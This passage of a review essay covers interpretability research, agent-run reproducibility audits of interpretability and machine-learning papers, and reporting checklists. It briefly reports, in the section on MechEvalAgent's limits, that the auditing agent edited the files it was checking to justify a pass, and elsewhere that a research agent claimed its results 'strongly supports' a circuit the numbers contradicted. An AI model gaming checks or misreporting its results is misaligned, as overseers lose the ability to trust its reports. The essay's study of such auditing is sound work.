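These results weaken the case that researchers need SAEs, but they don't show that SAE features are wrong. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. But Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 comparison in which SAE features were more specific than neurons. The low ratings from 2023 may also have been fair for the small model and the tools of the time.

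Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A reply published in late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), challenges how far the new findings extend. It measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000.

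This is compatible with each neuron being readable, but it means that a complete explanation of one predicted word could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, far more than a person could check. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that one purpose of this research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not hold in those situations, so researchers would have to test them on unusual inputs as well.

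## Re-running interpretability papers and rules for reporting them

Studies of neurons and sparse autoencoders depend on a lot of code, and peer reviewers rarely have the time or computing power to run it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs the code. It found faults in nearly all of the 30 pieces of interpretability research it checked, ten of which were by human researchers. Many of the faults were broken or missing code, which makes a finding harder to check but does not make it false.

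### An agent that runs the code

The ten human-written items were repositories of code and data that researchers release with a paper. An AI research agent produced the other 20, half by repeating published studies and half by exploring open questions, such as how a language model recognises sarcasm.

The checking agent, MechEvalAgent, answered yes-or-no questions about each item. Some were about coherence, such as whether the conclusions matched the recorded results and whether the report gave error bars or another measure of uncertainty. Others were about reproducibility, such as whether the code ran and whether a fresh run gave numbers within 5% of the originals. A few were about whether the finding or method carried over to at least one new model, input or task. The agent could not see the original report during the fresh run, so it could not copy the reported numbers.

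Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. By this standard, over 90% of the items had at least one reproducibility failure and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These percentages can be high even when most checks pass, because each added check gives an item another chance to fail.

Three of the researchers also applied the checklist by hand, with one judging each item, and found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and 51 others. It gave the same answer as the human judge on more than 80% of the checks.

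Two restricted versions of the agent did much worse. One read only the final report, and the other could read the code but not run it. On average, their answers matched the human ones about 45% of the time, roughly chance level for yes-or-no questions. Both marked too many checks as failed, which is partly unavoidable because an evaluator that can't run code can't confirm that it works. Still, the results show that an AI reviewer can settle little of the checklist from the text alone.

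The 51 extra problems are probably less serious than they sound, because many may concern repeated code, which doesn't affect whether a result is right. The agent and the humans disagreed most about whether code repeated earlier code unnecessarily. They matched on only 30–40% of the 30 items, leaving about 18 to 21 disagreements, and the agent tended to object to repetition that the humans accepted. If Bai and colleagues counted each failed check as one problem, repeated code could account for more than a third of the 51.

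The humans also found 20 problems that the agent missed. For example, one report gave a neuron a score of +0.13 as if it applied to a whole task, when it came from a single translation test. In another case, though, the agent's judgement was better. A human had criticised a project for switching to a different model without a reason, but the code switched only when the intended model failed to load.

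### Faults in the human-written repositories

The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of their checks, compared with 75.0% for the agent-made repeated studies and 75.7% for the agent-made studies of open questions. The largest difference was in statistics. Six of the ten human-written repositories passed the check on reporting uncertainty, but none of the 20 agent-made studies did. The 90% and 80% failure figures cover all 30 items, so they don't estimate failure rates for human research alone.

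One repository belonged to a paper on making a language model forget a concept. The paper reports that the model resisted attacks meant to recover the concept, and it includes an analysis of the model's internal activity. The repository contained no code for either experiment. Other researchers could still try the method, but they could not repeat the most direct tests of whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden.

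Another repository, from a study of how language models track what characters in a story believe, had a file that would not open because it lacked a closing bracket. This makes the experiment harder to repeat, but it is not evidence against the finding.

Findings failed to carry over to new cases only in human-written repositories. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code that the researchers had written for one type of model, so these failures may also reflect the code more than the findings. Passing these checks is also weak evidence, because one successful example was enough. With some models, the agent checked only whether the general role of the early layers carried over, which the human judges considered insufficient.

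The study shows that running code reveals faults that reading misses, but ten repositories are too few to show how common those faults are in interpretability research. Only one judge rated each item, so the study could not measure how often experts would agree. The judges were also authors of the paper, and they gave the agent's verdicts an average rating above 4.7 out of 5. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, and the researchers then restricted its access to them.

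### Whether the code runs, the number recurs and the explanation follows

A re-run can fail in three ways, with very different consequences for an explanation claim. Bai and colleagues' examples include all three. Two of the examples involve circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly carry out one task.

| Question | Example of a failure | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | A file lacks a closing bracket | Nobody can check the result until someone repairs the file |
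| Does the number recur? | An agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but a re-run gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples | The reported number came from a smaller test than readers would assume |
| Does the explanation follow from the number? | An agent wrote that its results "strongly supports" a circuit that scored −4.2% of the model's normal performance | The evidence contradicts the claim |

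Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that a model uses for questions it cannot answer, but removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the network. Even if a re-run reproduced that number exactly, the claim would still be unsupported.

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, examined how often a failed re-run points to a fault in the paper. They used an agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers for a conference called STAI-X. Of the 85 checks that did not succeed, 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for a correction or clarification. For example, private data or a very long experiment can prevent a re-run even if nobody made a mistake. Of the 48 checks that succeeded, three still revealed something for the authors to clarify or correct.

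Whether a re-run succeeds also depends on what the authors release. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the best agent reproduced 41% of machine-learning papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights, and 12% of those without code. Missing material probably explains much of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the three groups contained different papers.

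Different teams can reach different verdicts on the same paper. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructed coding agents to identify each conference paper's major claims and test them one by one. Participants examined 2,226 papers, according to Abid's summary in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of them and at least one false or contested claim in 23%, while independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Dong and colleagues mention one case where the organisers withdrew an accusation of error because the re-run had compared running times in different units.

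Even one agent can vary from run to run. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports 12 completed runs on four papers. The runs differed in how the agent divided a paper into claims, how closely it matched the paper's numbers, and what it accepted as evidence.

Re-running an experiment cannot settle whether its result supports the explanation drawn from it. The classifiers that detected sentiment in BERT's activations would presumably score well every time, but a new comparison with random networks raised doubt about them. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) treats reporting a finding and drawing inferences from it as separate parts of careful research. Its example is a system with a high score on a mathematics benchmark. One could conclude that the system answers textbook questions in linear algebra accurately, or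 that it reasons like a human expert. The second conclusion needs much more support.

### What the proposed rules would make authors disclose

The checklist that Moshkovitz and colleagues propose for explainability papers mostly concerns this last step, from evidence to claim. It asks authors to:

- define precisely what the explanation should achieve and for whom;
- make claims that an experiment could refute;
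- test faithfulness in a way that suits the stated goal, since a picture alone does not count;
- describe a concrete use, which excludes vague statements such as "helps trust";
- test the method with users in its intended setting, or use a substitute measure that researchers have validated for that task.

This would have changed the LIME paper, for example, which did not define what features would be correct to highlight. But the checklist does not require authors to report how many methods, settings or examples they tried, so a paper could satisfy all five points and still report selectively.

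Zhou and colleagues deal with selection more directly in their guidelines for genomics. They group the guidelines by the effort required and consider the low-effort ones mandatory.

| Effort | What authors should do | What readers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Apply at least three explanation methods of different kinds | How far the methods agree |
| Low | Compare the scores with random ones, and consider shuffled DNA sequences | Whether the explanations do better than chance |
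| Low | Set numerical criteria before looking at the explanations | What would have counted as a failure |
| Low | Report results for all test cases, and say how they chose any examples | How typical the examples are |
| Moderate | Remove the highest-ranked letters and compare the effect with random removal | Whether the explanations are faithful on this test |
| Moderate | Test uncertain as well as confident predictions, and different kinds of sequence | Where the method fails |
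| High | Sample laboratory targets at random across the range of scores, register them in advance and report every result | How often experiments contradict the explanations |

The rule about examples probably brings the most benefit for the effort, since authors can state how they chose their examples in one sentence. The random comparisons take only a little more effort.

The rule about using three methods is less convincing. Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree, but methods that define importance differently can disagree even when they all work correctly. Olteanu and colleagues also warn that presenting a "kitchen sink" of metrics and methods can replace thinking about which are appropriate. Requiring authors to explain why one method suits their claim may tell readers more than having them report three without a reason.

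Preregistration means publishing a study's plan and expected results before carrying it out. For a removal test, researchers could register the fill value, the score, the rival methods and the number of pictures. Readers could then see whether the published setting was planned or was chosen from several because it gave the best result. Olteanu and colleagues recommend preregistration to discourage authors from choosing what to report after seeing the results. They give reasons to expect this effect but do not measure it.

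Medical researchers already have several reporting guidelines for AI, including TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, CLAIM for medical imaging, and DECIDE-AI for early trials of decision-support systems in clinics. According to Al-Hammad and colleagues, these guidelines encourage authors to describe how they developed and validated a model and how they intend clinicians to use it, but are not specific to explanations in dental imaging. A study could therefore describe its patients, accuracy and intended use thoroughly and still include a heatmap that nobody had tested for faithfulness.

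### Whether checklists have changed reporting

The rules for explanation papers date from 2026, so it is too early to expect evidence of their effect. Older checklists cover machine learning in general. The NeurIPS conference introduced one in 2019, after researchers had found recurring gaps in how papers described their experiments. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of responding reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a submission.

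*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) reports that language-processing authors seemed to provide eight of ten kinds of information more often after a checklist came into use than in a sample of 50 papers from 2018. But the later figures come from the authors' own answers, while researchers checked the 2018 papers by hand, so generous answers could explain some of the rise. Reporting then hardly changed over the following year.

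The largest study found little sign that conference checklists improved reporting. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five conferences for seven kinds of information, such as a link to code or a description of the hardware. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, but much of the rise came before the checklists. The researchers compared yearly trends before and after each conference introduced its checklist or, at ICLR, an optional statement. Only 15 of the 35 trends rose faster afterwards, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

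Checklists may still have an effect. The comparison covers only two years after ICML introduced its checklist, and some items had little room to improve, such as open datasets, which reached 91%. Authors who submit to several conferences may also have changed their habits everywhere after NeurIPS introduced its checklist. At NeurIPS itself, five of the seven trends rose faster after the checklist, compared with 10 of 28 at the other four conferences. But with only seven trends, chance alone would produce five or more about 23% of the time.

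Hardware reporting is the clearest exception. The share of papers describing hardware rose faster after the change at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the yearly increase went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. A checklist may work best for simple facts that authors know and have no reason to hide, and less well for failed settings or unflattering heatmaps, which they have more reason to leave out.

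A "yes" on a checklist can also hide missing code or code that doesn't match the paper. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to examine 100 papers. Code had been released for 87 of them, but the agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. It also reported 609 discrepancies, such as descriptions that did not match the code. Machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial, so most are probably real.

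### Cost, box-ticking and exploratory work

Full re-runs are expensive. SAI, a company co-founded by a co-author of *The Story is Not the Science*, used AI agents to review all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives a median cost of about $8,900 per full reproduction, and more than $100,000 for 17 papers. Only eight papers had more than 80% of their claims reproduced, though the sources disagree on the total. The news article says 105, while 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) says 92. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments. Explanations of commercial models may also become impossible to re-test if a company retires the model.

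Automated checking is becoming cheaper and better. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI systems on economics papers. The share of errors detected by the best system rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months, and the lowest price for finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. The tests covered known types of error in another field, and a system that finds nearly all errors may still raise false alarms. But the cost of checking whether code matches a paper is becoming a weaker reason not to do it, although laboratory experiments and user studies remain expensive.

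Researchers also need a reason to replicate papers. In 2026, NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official conference track. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR, and the organisers welcome successful, partial and failed replications.

Disclosing a study's details takes much less work than re-running it, but filling in long forms still takes time. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that checklists are mentally demanding, duplicate work and have seldom been widely adopted. They found that 96.5% of the benchmark results they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. This favours short checklists limited to details that would change a reader's judgement.

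Box-ticking is a more serious problem, because a well-written answer can make a paper look better than it is. Dong and colleagues describe a test of an AI assistant that judges authors' checklist answers against their manuscripts. The assistant gave better evaluations after the explanations for the answers were rewritten, although the manuscripts had not changed. Their own audit avoided some of this by testing the answers. Authors named the command that should produce each table or figure, an agent tried to run it, and human reviewers approved any complaint before the authors saw it. The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, and a paper could not appear in the proceedings until its issues were resolved. Authors supplied missing files, corrected code or clarified what they had promised, and the reviewers closed all 20 issues, in some cases without a full reproduction.

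Strict rules could also harm exploratory work, where researchers do not yet know what they are looking for. Lapuschkin and colleagues could not have preregistered the copyright tag in the horse pictures because they discovered it by looking at heatmaps. Olteanu and colleagues accept this point and reserve mandatory preregistration for studies that test a hypothesis. Once Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on the tag, they could have registered their next experiment, including which pictures they would edit and what the classifier should do if the explanation was right.
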